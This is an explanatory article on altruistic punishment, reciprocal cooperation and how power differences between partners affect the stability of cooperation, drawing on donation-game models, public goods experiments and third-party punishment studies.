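# Altruistic punishment and the stability of cooperation when power differences between agents change

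## What do reciprocity, punishment and power mean here?

Altruistic punishment benefits others but leaves the punisher worse off. Biologists and economists study it as one explanation for why unrelated agents cooperate when each would do better in the short term by taking help and giving none. Another explanation is reciprocal altruism, in which an agent gives something up to help a partner because the partner is likely to return the help later. Both explanations require cheats to have something to lose. In many basic models, agents are also equally strong, so each can reward or hurt the other. Real partners are seldom equally strong, and their relative strength changes over time. One state grows richer than its neighbour, a child outgrows a parent, and AI systems may become more powerful than the people who built them. Whether cooperation survives such changes depends on what sustained it.

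### The donation game

The simplest model of the puzzle is the donation game. Two agents choose at the same time whether to give up an amount *c* to provide the other with a larger benefit *b*. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* introduces the game with two men, John and Bill, each of whom produces a blood factor that the other lacks. The donor loses something by giving blood, but the recipient gains more. John's payoffs are as follows, using *c* = 2 and *b* = 6 as an example.

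| | Bill donates | Bill refuses |
|---|---|---|
| John donates | *b* − *c* = 4 | −*c* = −2 |
| John refuses | *b* = 6 | 0 |

If both donate, each ends with 4, and if both refuse, each ends with nothing. But John is better off by 2 if he refuses, whatever Bill does, and the same is true for Bill. So two agents who each look after their own payoff both end with nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, which is one kind of social dilemma.

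Natural selection also works against helping. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, considers a population of *N* individuals who all meet one another, of whom *i* help and the rest defect, meaning that they accept help and give none. A helper's average payoff is *b*(*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *c*, and a defector's is *bi*/(*N* − 1). A defector therefore earns *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1) more than a helper, however many helpers there are. Helpers decline until none remain, and the population's average payoff falls as they do.

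Repetition can change the outcome. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated individuals could profit from helping each other if they met repeatedly, an idea known as reciprocal altruism. Neighbours who feed each other's cats during the holidays practise it. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that the best reply to a partner who plays tit-for-tat over many rounds is to keep helping rather than always refuse.

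Some animals also behave this way. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which pairs of small birds called flycatchers could help neighbours attack an owl. Of 32 pairs, 30 helped neighbours who had helped them before, and 2 stayed at their own nest. None helped neighbours who had earlier failed to help. A general tendency to attack owls would not explain this difference.

Cooperation is *stable* when no agent gains by departing from it while the others keep to it. Two parents who take turns driving their children to school have a stable arrangement if skipping a turn would leave either of them driving on more mornings overall. Many cooperative habits are unstable. If John donates no matter what Bill does, Bill gains 2 in every round by refusing, however long they go on meeting. For their cooperation to be stable, John's help has to depend on Bill's. Tooby and Cosmides (1996)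 apply the point to populations: reciprocators can hold out against non-reciprocators if they detect and exclude them.

### Who punishes, and at whose expense

Refusing a cheat further help is a milder response than punishment, which *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* defines as accepting a loss in order to harm the cheat.

In second-party punishment, the victim punishes the cheater, as when a tenant gives up a weekend to prepare a court claim against a landlord who wrongly kept the deposit. In third-party punishment, the punisher is someone the cheating did not harm. For example, a woman at the front of a queue might scold a man for pushing in behind her. He does not delay her, and she risks a quarrel by speaking up. The experiments in *Third party punishment and social norms* (2004) put people in a similar position, where the violation does not affect their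 own payoff and they must pay to punish it.

Whether punishment is altruistic depends on what the punisher and others gain and lose by it, and victims can punish altruistically too. For example, a tourist might spend an hour on the last day of a holiday reporting a taxi driver's rigged meter. The tourist will never ride with that driver again, but later passengers will pay the honest fare. Because the tourist is the victim, this is second-party punishment as well as altruistic punishment. Elster (2005) describes the general pattern, in which A punishes B for cheating and B then behaves better towards C. In many of the experiments that Elster discusses, the players know that they will not face the same partner twice, so A cannot be punishing B to get better treatment for A. Elster calls the punishment altruistic "at least in its consequences", which leaves open A's motive, and that may simply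 be anger.

Punishment is an investment when the victim expects to keep dealing with the cheat, because the victim may recover what it loses by punishing if the cheat then behaves better. When punishers do not recover that loss, it is unclear who will punish, since each agent would rather leave it to others. An agent that cooperates but leaves punishment to others is a *second-order free rider*.

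### Four abilities that make up power

"Power" is too broad to model as a single quantity. The glossary in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* defines power as the ability to elicit particular behaviours in others, and divides it into dominance, which rests on coercion, and leverage, which comes from having something desirable that others cannot take by force, such as a skill or information. *Dominance in humans* (Zeng et al.) makes a similar distinction for people, who yield both to those who can harm them and to those who can withhold benefits.

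Besides the abilities to benefit and to harm a partner, two others matter for cooperation. These are the ability to resist harm, because an attack deters only an agent it can hurt, and the ability to do without the partner, because a refusal of help deters only an agent that needs the help. A power asymmetry is then a difference between agents in any of these four abilities.

An agent can be strong in one of these and weak in another. The only doctor in a remote valley can help the neighbours more than anyone else there, but has no defence against an armed gang that wants the medicine. An armed band that spends the winter beside a farming village can harm the farmers, who can do little to hurt it. But the band eats their grain and will starve by spring if it drives them away, so the farmers have some power over it that a comparison of weapons would not show.

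### The deterrence condition

All of this fits into one inequality. An agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to cheat when the gain from cheating is no larger than the future cooperation it would lose plus the punishment it can expect:

*g* ≤ *L* + *F*

Here *g* is the one-off gain from cheating. *L* is the value of the cooperation lost, discounted for the chance that the partners would not have met again anyway. *F* is the total expected harm from punishment by the victim and bystanders, with each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A threat adds to *F* only if it is credible, meaning that whoever made it would find it worth carrying out when the time came.

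To see the condition at work, return to John and Bill, and suppose that Bill answers a single refusal by never donating again. If John refuses once, he gets 6 instead of 4, so *g* = 2. After that he loses 4 in every round that would have taken place. Write *w* for the continuation probability, the chance that the two will meet again after the present round. The next round happens with probability *w*, the one after it with probability *w*², and so on:

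*L* = (*b* − *c*)(*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …) = (*b* − *c*) × *w*/(1 − *w*)

With *w* = 0.8, *L* is 4 × 4 = 16, and John is better off honest. With *w* = 0.2, *L* is only 4 × 0.25 = 1, and he is better off cheating unless the threat of punishment is large enough. Suppose Bill punishes cheating with probability one half and does harm worth 1, and three bystanders would each do the same harm with probability one quarter. Then *F* = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so *L* + *F* = 2.25, and John is better off honest. If two of the bystanders leave, the sum drops to 1.75 and he is better off cheating. In this example, punishment matters most when the partners are unlikely to meet again, which is also when the victim has least to gain from punishing.

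With no punishment at all, *F* is zero and the inequality simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*. This is, apart from the borderline case, the rule that Nowak gives for direct reciprocity: the chance of another meeting must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. For John and Bill the threshold is one third. (Partners who differ in what they give and receive have a threshold each.)

The size of *L* also depends on how the partner responds. Permanent refusal deters strongly, but people make mistakes, and even under tit-for-tat one accidental refusal can set off a long run of retaliation. Generous tit-for-tat deals with this by sometimes helping a partner who has just refused, but this weakens deterrence. If Bill forgives with probability *x*, John loses only *b*(1 − *x*) in the round after a single refusal. When the two are almost certain to meet again, John does not gain by refusing as long as *x* is at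 most 1 − *c*/*b*, the level of forgiveness Nowak reports for the strategy. Here that is two thirds. If Bill forgives more often, John gains by refusing.

Each of the four abilities changes a particular part of the inequality, and often the partner's side as well. Suppose agent A becomes stronger relative to agent B.

| A becomes better able to | A's reasons not to cheat B | B's reasons not to cheat A |
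|---|---|---|
| benefit B | little direct change | *L* rises, because B has more to lose |
| harm B | *g* may rise, because A can seize things; *F* may fall, because B fears retaliation | *F* rises |
| resist harm | *F* falls | *g* may fall, because A is harder to rob |
| do without B | *L* falls | little direct change |

An agent that improves in all four ways therefore has less and less reason to cooperate, while its partner has more and more. Cooperation is harder to sustain on the strong side, mainly because the stronger agent becomes more independent and safer. An increase in A's ability to help B does not by itself weaken A's reason to cooperate.

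*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) reports an experiment that separates two sources of strength. In its symmetrical game, each player could change the other's outcome by 40 points and their own by 20, which is equivalent to a donation game with *b* = 40 and *c* = 20. In one unequal version, the weaker player could change the stronger player's outcome by only 20. In the other, the stronger player could gain 40 by competing, while the weaker player could gain 20. Wildschut and Insko assigned 398 students to positions in these games for a single round. Students in strong positions competed more than those in equal or weak positions, whatever the source of their strength.

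The payoffs offer a plainer explanation for this than the idea that power makes people ruthless. In both unequal games the strong player's *b* equaled *c*, so that player earned the same from mutual cooperation as from mutual competition, while everyone else stood to gain 20 points from mutual cooperation. In a repeated version, *L* for the strong player would have been zero. The students played only once, so nobody faced retaliation in any condition, and the result concerns how willing people are to cooperate without it. They seem to be less willing when mutual cooperation earns them nothing extra.

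### Fixed, growing and overwhelming advantages

Whether cooperation survives a difference in power is really three separate questions, since the inequality behaves differently in each case.

When the advantage is fixed, *L* and *F* differ between the two agents but do not change. Cooperation needs the condition to hold for both agents. This is possible in principle, as with the armed band beside the village, which is far stronger than the farmers and has a great deal to lose. But Nowak warns that direct reciprocity requires both individuals to be able to provide help, and that human encounters are often too asymmetric or too brief for that.

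A growing advantage undermines cooperation more, because *L* depends on future rounds. Suppose that Bill's blood is worth 6 to John today but, because John is recovering, will be worth 3 in the next round and 1.5 in the round after. John still loses 2 by donating. With *w* = 0.8 and no expected change, *L* was 16. Now John expects a net gain of 1 from the next round, with probability 0.8, and after that he would lose more from the exchange than he gained. *L* has fallen to 0.8 at most, well below the 2 that he gains by cheating today, even though today's exchange is the same as before. If Bill can foresee the recovery, he has reason to act before it happens.

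In the last case the advantage is so large that *L* and *F* both approach zero. The condition becomes *g* ≤ 0, so any gain from cheating, however small, makes cheating worthwhile. If such an agent still behaves well, its reason is something other than fear of the weaker side, such as concern for its partner.

An earlier laboratory experiment that Wildschut and Insko describe came close to this. Three groups of four people folded different origami figures, which they could keep, trade, and exchange for money at the end. One group's figures were more valuable and easier to make, and it didn't need to trade because the rules let it confiscate the other groups' figures. It earned more than the others and treated them with what the original researchers called "remarkable callousness". This may be partly because it was a group, since groups compete harder than individuals even when power is equal.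 Wildschut and Insko also caution that few relationships outside the laboratory, if any, leave the weaker side with no influence over the stronger.

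## When does reciprocity hold between unequal partners?

Most partnerships fall between full equality and the one-sidedness of the origami experiment. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much inequality reciprocity can withstand in the donation game. Agents can respond to a cheat only by refusing further help, so the model leaves out unequal power to punish. It also keeps the inequality between two partners fixed throughout their interactions.

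Two farmers each spend a day a week working on the other's land, one with a tractor and the other with a spade. Both lose a day, but the farmer with the tractor provides far more benefit than she receives. Colnaghi and colleagues define power in this way, as the ability to provide a larger benefit. The strong partner's help is worth (1 + α)*b* to the weak partner, and the weak partner's help is worth (1 − α)*b* to the strong one, where α measures the inequality and is at least 0 but less than 1. Helping costs each of them *c*. When both help, they receive 2*b* in total whatever α is, so inequality changes only each partner's share of the benefit.

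The division favours the weak partner. With *b* = 1, *c* = 0.4 and α = 0.3, each partner gives up 0.4 per round. The strong partner receives 0.7, a net gain of 0.3, and the weak partner receives 1.3, a net gain of 0.9.

### The threshold for stable reciprocity

Each agent in the model either plays tit-for-tat or always refuses. Suppose the weak partner plays tit-for-tat. If the strong partner does the same, it gains (1 − α)*b* − *c* in every round. The relationship lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, where *w* is again the continuation probability. If the strong partner always refuses, it receives (1 − α)*b* in the first round, pays nothing, and gets nothing afterwards. Reciprocating is better when

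[(1 − α)*b* − *c*]/(1 − *w*) > (1 − α)*b*

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives

(1 − α)*b* − *c* > (1 − α)*b* − *w*(1 − α)*b*

and the first term on each side cancels, which leaves

*w* > *c*/((1 − α)*b*)

The same steps for the weak partner give *w* > *c*/((1 + α)*b*), which is easier to satisfy. Cooperation needs both partners, so the strong partner's threshold decides the matter. At α = 0 the two thresholds are the same, and the formula becomes Nowak's rule for equals. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.4:

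| α | Strong partner's net gain per round | Weak partner's net gain per round | *w* the strong partner needs | *w* the weak partner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | above 0.40 | above 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | above 0.57 | above 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | above 0.80 | above 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | none is enough | above 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.4, it is enough for the partners to expect an average of fewer than two rounds together, while a threshold of 0.8 requires five. When α is 0.6 or higher, the strong partner gives up at least as much as it receives, so it has no reason to help, however many rounds follow. Wildschut and Insko's strong players were in the same position.

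Either partner saves 0.4 by refusing to help, but the strong partner has less future help to lose, so only the strong partner is tempted to defect. Colnaghi and colleagues contrast their result with the saying that power corrupts, since even a strong agent with ordinary motives would stop cooperating.

Inequality also makes reciprocity harder to start. In a population of strong and weak agents, universal refusal is always stable, and universal reciprocity is also stable when *w* is above the threshold. The outcome then depends on how many agents reciprocate at the start. According to the model's equations, with *w* = 0.8 and no inequality, an agent gains by reciprocating if more than a sixth of its partners do. At α = 0.3, a strong agent needs a third of its weak partners to reciprocate, and at α = 0.4 it needs half.

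When α rises, the strong partner gives more and the weak partner gives less, so the total benefit stays at 2*b*. Only the drop in what the weak partner gives raises the strong partner's threshold. The result is therefore about partners who become less useful to the strong agent. If the first farmer buys a bigger tractor but her neighbour's day of digging is still worth *b* to her, her threshold stays at *c*/*b*.

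### Other rates of exchange

Tit-for-tat trades one favour for one favour, which is a poor rate for the strong partner, but the two could agree on a different rate. Suppose α = 0.6, where tit-for-tat fails completely, and the weak partner helps in every round while the strong partner helps in every second round. Over two rounds the strong partner receives 0.8 and gives up 0.4, and the weak partner receives 1.6 and gives up 0.8, so both gain. If each partner responds to a breach by never helping again, then with *w* = 0.8 the strong partner saves 0.4 by skipping its turn but loses future gains worth about 0.89. The weak partner saves 0.4 by refusing to help but loses at least 1.24. The arrangement is stable when *w* is at least about 0.64.

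The strong partner profits if it gives fewer than (1 − α)*b*/*c* favours for each one it receives, and the weak partner profits if it receives more than *c*/((1 + α)*b*) for each one it gives. At α = 0.6 these limits are 1 and 0.25, and any rate between them benefits both partners. The limits meet when α reaches about 0.92, and above that no rate benefits both.

Colnaghi and colleagues leave out such arrangements. They argue that no cooperative strategy can outcompete constant refusal if tit-for-tat cannot. That seems right for equal partners, but the example shows that it is wrong for unequal ones. Reciprocity can survive more inequality than their formula suggests if the partners can settle on a rate.

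Unequal partners may not agree on how often each should help. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) distinguishes two aims that coincide when partners are equal. One is equal payoffs, and the other is payoffs in proportion to what each side would gain if both always helped. At α = 0.6, equal payoffs would require the strong partner to help in only two rounds out of five, while proportional payoffs would leave it with no gain, because it gains nothing when both always help.

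### When agents are sometimes strong and sometimes weak

Few agents are the stronger party in every encounter. A hunter with meat to spare today may have none next week. Colnaghi and colleagues therefore built a second model in which half of all encounters are between equals, and in the other half an agent is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker partner. An agent can either reciprocate or refuse in each of these three positions, which gives eight possible strategies. An opportunist, for example, reciprocates with equals and stronger partners but refuses to help weaker ones.

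Whether opportunism benefits a player depends on the game. In the *snowdrift game*, a drift blocks the road for two drivers, and the road opens for both if at least one of them shovels. Suppose that an open road is worth 1 to each driver and that the work of clearing it takes away 0.8 in total. If both shovel, they split the work and get 0.6 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 0.2 and the other gets 1. If neither shovels, both get nothing. The best reply to a driver who stays in the car is therefore to shovel, whereas the best reply to a player who defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect too.

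Suppose two opportunists meet with α = 0.5. In the snowdrift game, the strong one stays in the car and gets 0.5, while the weak one shovels alone and gets 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, which is more than the 0 it would get by refusing. In the donation game, the strong one again gets 0.5, but the weak one loses 0.4 by helping and would do better to refuse. Opportunism needs partners who gain by cooperating anyway, and of these two games, only the snowdrift game gives the weak one that incentive.

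In the snowdrift game, a weak partner who plays tit-for-tat shovels once for an idle companion and then stops, so an opportunist loses more when relationships are long. In the simulations, opportunism beat the other strategies at low to intermediate values of *w*, and reciprocating with everyone won at higher values. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only strategy that took account of power and ever did best was reciprocating only with equals, and this happened only in large populations for a narrow range of *w*. In both games, the average rate of cooperation fell as α rose.

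Opportunists do well in the snowdrift game partly because an agent that shovels while weak has the road cleared for it when it is strong. An agent that is always weak shovels but never has the road cleared for it. When positions are fixed, full cooperation in the snowdrift game requires the same *w* as in the donation game.

### Wealth and productivity

Other researchers have found that some inequality helps cooperation. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies a public goods game in which each player receives an income every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The game multiplies each player's contribution by that player's productivity *r* and divides the result equally among the players. If two players both have *r* = 1.6, a token in the pot returns 0.8 to each of them, so the giver loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8, much like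 a donation.

Hauser and colleagues proved that full contributions by everyone are sustainable only if each player *i* with an income *e* satisfies

(*w*/*n*) × Σ *r*ⱼ*e*ⱼ ≥ (1 − *r*ᵢ/*n*) × *e*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of players and the sum runs over everyone except *i*. On the left is the benefit that *i* can expect from the others' contributions in the next round, and on the right is what *i* saves by withholding now. For two players this is the same kind of rule as before. Each needs *w* to be at least its own net cost divided by the benefit it receives. The table applies the rule to a total income of 100 tokens per round, with the productivities that Hauser and colleagues used in their experiment.

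| Incomes | Productivities | Lowest *w* for full cooperation | Who has most reason to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | both equally |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | the richer player |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | the less productive player |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | the richer player |
| 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | none is enough | the richer player |

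Unequal wealth alone has much the same effect as α in the donation game. The richer player can withhold more and stands to receive less, so it has reason to cooperate only if it expects the interaction to last longer.

Unequal productivity has the opposite effect from the one Colnaghi and colleagues' model suggests. The more productive player is the stronger one by their definition, because its tokens do the partner more good. Yet when incomes are equal, the less productive player is more tempted to cheat, because contributors share in what they produce. After getting its own share back, the more productive player loses only 0.05 per token contributed, while the other loses 0.35. In the donation game, givers get nothing back from their own gifts, so both players lose the same amount. The two models give different results for the stronger player because strength means something different in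 each. The farmer's tractor gives her no extra reason to help if it benefits only her neighbour's land, but it does if draining his field also drains hers.

For the same reason, making one player richer can help cooperation, as long as that player is the more productive one. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player gets about 2.2 times the other's income, and a *w* of about 0.17 is then enough. Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, confirm that more productive players should receive more, but find that making cooperation resilient requires less inequality than maximising the group's welfare does.

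Hauser and colleagues tested the predictions on 436 people, paired online for at least 20 rounds. Pairs gained the most when the richer player was also the more productive one, and contributed much less when the richer player was the less productive. Most richer players gave the same *share* of their income as their partner when they were the more productive, but often gave only the same *amount* when they were the less productive. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated these conditions with students in Beijing and again found the largest gains when the richer player was also the more productive.

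In Wang and colleagues' experiment, pairs still contributed about 55% of their income when the richer player was the less productive, although the formula rules out full cooperation in that case. The players may have been matching amounts. If the richer player contributes only 25 of its 75 tokens, to match its partner's 25, the pair contributes half of its total income. The richer player then pays 8.75 tokens and receives 23.75, and the *w* it needs drops to 0.37. Contributing less makes cooperation worthwhile for the richer player, as helping only every second round does for the strong partner.

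Players found it harder to settle on a contribution rate when the game had no obvious one. In another version, Wang and colleagues paid a fixed reward only if contributions reached a target, as when a village needs a certain sum to build a flood wall. In this version, unequal incomes reduced the group's gains even if the richer player was more productive. Many early rounds failed because the players together gave too little or too much. Wang and colleagues think that richer players may have considered equal amounts fair while poorer players preferred equal shares of income. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) pooled data from 24 public goods experiments and found that richer players contributed a smaller share of their income as inequality grew, while the share that poorer players contributed did not change significantly.

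### What people do in unequal prisoner's dilemmas

The formula implies that cooperation can last only if *w* is high enough for the partner who gains less from it, however much the other gains. *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (Bland, Bochet and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 770 students. Mutual cooperation paid both players 9 in one version of the game, both players 6 in another, and one player 9 and the other 6 in a third. In every version, both players got 3 if both defected, and if only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 0. The player who gets 6 from mutual cooperation needs a *w* of at least 0.57, while the player who gets 9 needs only 0.14.

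With *w* = 0.8, students began by cooperating 70% of the time when both could earn 9, and 34% of the time when both could earn 6. When one could earn 9 and the other 6, the rate was 32%, so raising one player's reward increased cooperation only when the other's reward rose too. When partners swapped positions every round, so that each would earn 9 half the time, the rate was 50%. Bland and colleagues also used a separate game to measure how much each student disliked earning less than others. This did not predict who cooperated, so incentives explain the pattern better than envy does.

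An older and much smaller experiment suggests that something besides incentives affects cooperation. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007), pairs of students played 40 rounds together. In the unequal version, one player's payoffs were always two thirds of the other's. One gave up 6 to receive 12 and the other gave up 4 to receive 8, so the cost was half the benefit for both, as in the equal versions. The threshold formula therefore gives no reason to expect less cooperation, but students cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 59% and 70% in the two equal versions. Each version had only nine pairs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

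The players with lower payoffs broke off mutual cooperation nine times, and their partners did so twice. One student wrote of wanting both players to end up with the same amount. Pairs could have averaged 9 each if the lower-paid player had defected every fourth round while the other always cooperated, but no pair did this. One pair took turns defecting instead, which earned them 9 and 6 per round, less than the 12 and 8 they would have earned from constant cooperation. Earlier experiments reviewed by Beckenkamp and colleagues found that such schemes were hard to discover but stable once adopted, and that exchanging messages helped. Partners who cannot talk may therefore fail to use an unequal rate of exchange even when one is available.

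### Does hierarchy help groups cooperate?

Some psychologists argue that power differences benefit groups. Halevy and colleagues argued in 2011 that hierarchy is common because it gives people positions to work towards, supports a division of labour and reduces conflict. In their view, the benefits are greatest when members depend on one another's actions. *Hierarchical differentiation* cites research consistent with this, in which larger pay differences went with better results in professional basketball, where players must constantly adjust to each other, and with worse results in professional baseball, where they do so less.

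A basketball team mostly has to solve a coordination problem. If two players both want to take the last shot, the team may lose, and they can use an accepted ranking to settle who passes. The passer has little reason to do otherwise, since both want to win. The snowdrift game is somewhat similar, because the worst outcome comes when both agents insist on the better role. Colnaghi and colleagues compare it to a group in which everyone strives to lead and someone would do better by following. In the donation game, both partners already know who is stronger, but knowing this does not raise the (1 − α)*b* that the strong one receives.

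"Hierarchy" in this research also covers more than a difference in power. The highest-paid player on a basketball team has a contract and works for owners who can bench or trade a player who stops cooperating. The farmer with the tractor has nobody above her. If her neighbour's digging is no longer worth a day of her time, she needs another reason to keep helping him, such as the threat that other villagers would punish her for stopping.

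## Why do bystanders punish, and does it sustain cooperation?

If the farmer with the tractor stops helping her neighbour, the other villagers can punish her only at their own expense, for example by giving up the rent she pays for their barn. She has done nothing to them, so a villager who cared only about money would keep taking the rent. Yet many people give up money to punish in situations like this. Researchers disagree about how this behaviour could have evolved and whether it benefits groups.

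### Experiments on costly punishment

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment in 2002. They put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 money units per round to keep or put into a common project. Every unit in the project returned 0.4 to each member of the group, so a student who contributed all 20 units got back 8 and lost 12, while the other three gained 8 each. The groups changed after every round, and no two students met twice. In one condition, students could see what the others had contributed and pay one unit to take three from any of them. According to the summary in Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, contributions rose from round to round when students could punish and fell when they could not.

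A free rider who kept everything was 12 units better off, so the other members had to spend 4 units between them to cancel the gain. They would never meet the free rider again, so they got nothing back. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes a related experiment in which players paid to punish even though their targets would not find out until the session was over. Players kept contributing anyway, probably because they expected free riders to be punished, so punishment can deter people who have never experienced it.

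The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment were victims, since free riding had reduced their own earnings. In 2004 Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested bystanders. One student had 100 points and decided how many to give to a second student, who had none. A third student had 50 points and could spend them on punishing the giver, who lost three points for each one spent. About 60% of the 22 bystanders punished gifts of less than half. Givers who gave nothing lost 42 points on average, which left them with 58, or 8 more than an equal split would have.

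Fehr and Fischbacher also used a prisoner's dilemma. Two students each had 10 points and could keep them or send them to the other, and the experimenters tripled whatever a student sent. A student whose partner sent points earned 40 by keeping and 30 by sending. Of 24 bystanders, 11 punished a student who kept the points when the partner sent theirs, and the average loss was 10 points, almost exactly what the student gained by keeping. If both students kept their points, bystanders took less than 2 from each, although each had again earned 10 more than they would have by sending. Bystanders therefore came close to deterring students who expected their partner to send, but hardly deterred those who expected their partner to keep.

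Victims punish harder than bystanders do. In a direct comparison, for every 10 points by which a gift fell short of an equal split, the giver lost about 14 points if the recipient punished and about 6 if an uninvolved student did. Giving less than half was therefore still profitable when a single bystander punished, but not when the victim did. Two bystanders who each punished this hard would take about 12 points, enough to make it unprofitable, provided that neither relied on the other to punish.

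These experiments used students in Zurich. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including foragers, herders and city workers. In the bystander game, a giver chose how much of a day's wage to share with another player. The bystander had half a day's wage and could give up a fifth of it to take 30% of the stake from the giver. Two thirds of bystanders punished a giver who shared nothing. About 28% did so among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, compared with over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Much of this variation remained after accounting for differences in age, income, education and similar factors.

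Populations that punished more also gave more in a separate game without punishment. Henrich and colleagues read this as a sign that generosity and punishment spread together, though a correlation across so few populations cannot show which came first.

The games may also exaggerate how much people want to punish, because they give an indignant bystander no other way to respond. When Sebastian Lotz and colleagues also let third parties compensate the victim, about 40% both punished and compensated, 32% only compensated and 6% only punished.

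### The second-order free-rider problem

Suppose one villager turns down the farmer's rent, and the farmer starts helping her neighbour again. Everyone gains from living in a village where people keep their word, including the villagers who went on taking her money. These second-order free riders end up richer than the villager who punished her. If people imitate whoever is doing best, or if richer villagers raise more children, punishers become rarer until too few are left to deter cheats. Punishing the villagers who failed to punish creates the same problem, because it also requires a sacrifice that others can avoid.

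In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson pointed out that the punisher's disadvantage can be very small. Their model has cheats, cooperators who do not punish, and punishers, who contribute and punish every cheat in their group. All three share the benefits of cooperation equally, so only their losses differ. Let *c* be the amount a member loses by contributing, *d* the share of cheats in the group and *y* the share of punishers. A punisher would lose *k* by punishing if the whole group cheated, and a cheat would lose *p* if the whole group punished.

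| | Loss | Example: *c* = 2, *k* = 2, *p* = 8, with 1% cheats and 50% punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat | *p* × *y* | 4 |
| Cooperator who does not punish | *c* | 2 |
| Punisher | *c* + *k* × *d* | 2.02 |

In this example, cheating brings no net gain as long as more than a quarter of the group punishes. The punisher is worse off than the second-order free rider by *k* × *d*, which is 1 when half the group cheats but only 0.02 when 1% does. The difference shrinks because successful punishment leaves hardly anyone to punish. If nobody punishes, a cooperator is always 2 worse off than a cheat.

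A disadvantage of 0.02 would still eliminate punishers eventually, so Boyd and colleagues added competition between groups, in which groups with more cooperators tend to win conflicts and replace the losers. This advantage has to outweigh a loss of 0.02 rather than 2, so occasional conflicts can be enough to offset it. In their simulations, cooperation lasted in much larger groups when agents could punish than when they could not.

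The usual objection to such models is that migration mixes groups until they no longer differ. Fehr and Fischbacher reply that punishment slows the mixing, because cheats do badly when they move into a group of punishers. It is harder to explain how punishers first became common. In a group where 99% cheat, a lone punisher loses 1.98 on top of the cost of contributing and deters almost nobody.

### How punishers could become common

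*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) identifies competition between groups and the freedom not to take part as the two routes by which altruistic punishment could evolve. In a 2007 model of the second route by Christoph Hauert and colleagues, people who stay out of the common project receive a small fixed income, which is more than they would get in a group of cheats but less than in a group of contributors.

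When most people cheat, people do better by staying out, so they leave. Once most have left, a few contributors can do well together. Their success attracts cheats, and the cycle begins again. But while contributors are in the majority and nobody is cheating, punishers do exactly as well as other contributors and may become common by chance. If they do, cheats cannot return, so punishment can become established without conflict between groups.

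This argument assumes that people who stay out have no effect on those who take part, but they often do. A patient who pays for private treatment shortens the queue at the public hospital, while an expert who leaves a research group takes knowledge away from it. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) added these effects to the model in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*. Contributors put in 1, the pot is multiplied by *r*, and punishers give up 0.3 to take 1 from each cheat. If people who stay out receive 1 and affect nobody else, punishers prevail most of the time once *r* reaches about 2. That threshold falls to about 1.4 if each person who stays out adds 1 to the pot, and rises above 3 if each takes 1 away.

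Absentees who help the group can also prevent punishment from becoming established. In Song and colleagues' model, with *r* = 3 and an income of 0.5 for staying out, the population consists of punishers 86% of the time if absentees have no effect, but cheats take over completely if each absentee adds 1 to the pot. In a group of five where two stay out and three cheat, the absentees add 2 to the pot and each cheat receives 0.67, more than the 0.5 from staying out. Cheats then have no reason to leave, so contributors and punishers never get a chance to spread. This route to punishment therefore requires that cheats earn less from absentees' contributions than they would by staying out.

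### What punishers may get in return

Some punishers regain what they lose by punishing, and a classic definition from biology, cited in *Punishment* (2019), covers only these cases. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) used simulations to show how this can happen in groups. Punished agents can start contributing to avoid further punishment, and the punisher shares in the benefit. Agents do not have to punish every cheat they meet, which limits their losses. Modest punishment could then spread because it benefited the individual punisher, without any competition between groups. But this applies to punishers who stay in the same group as the cheat, and many bystanders do not.

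A bystander may instead gain a reputation by punishing. Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued in 2016 that punishing a cheat shows others that the punisher can be trusted. People need trustworthy partners but cannot observe trustworthiness directly. If trustworthy people lose less by punishing than others do, or gain more from it, then punishers are more likely to be trustworthy, and it makes sense to choose them as partners. The punisher then gets better partnerships, which make up for the loss, so the punishment is not altruistic.

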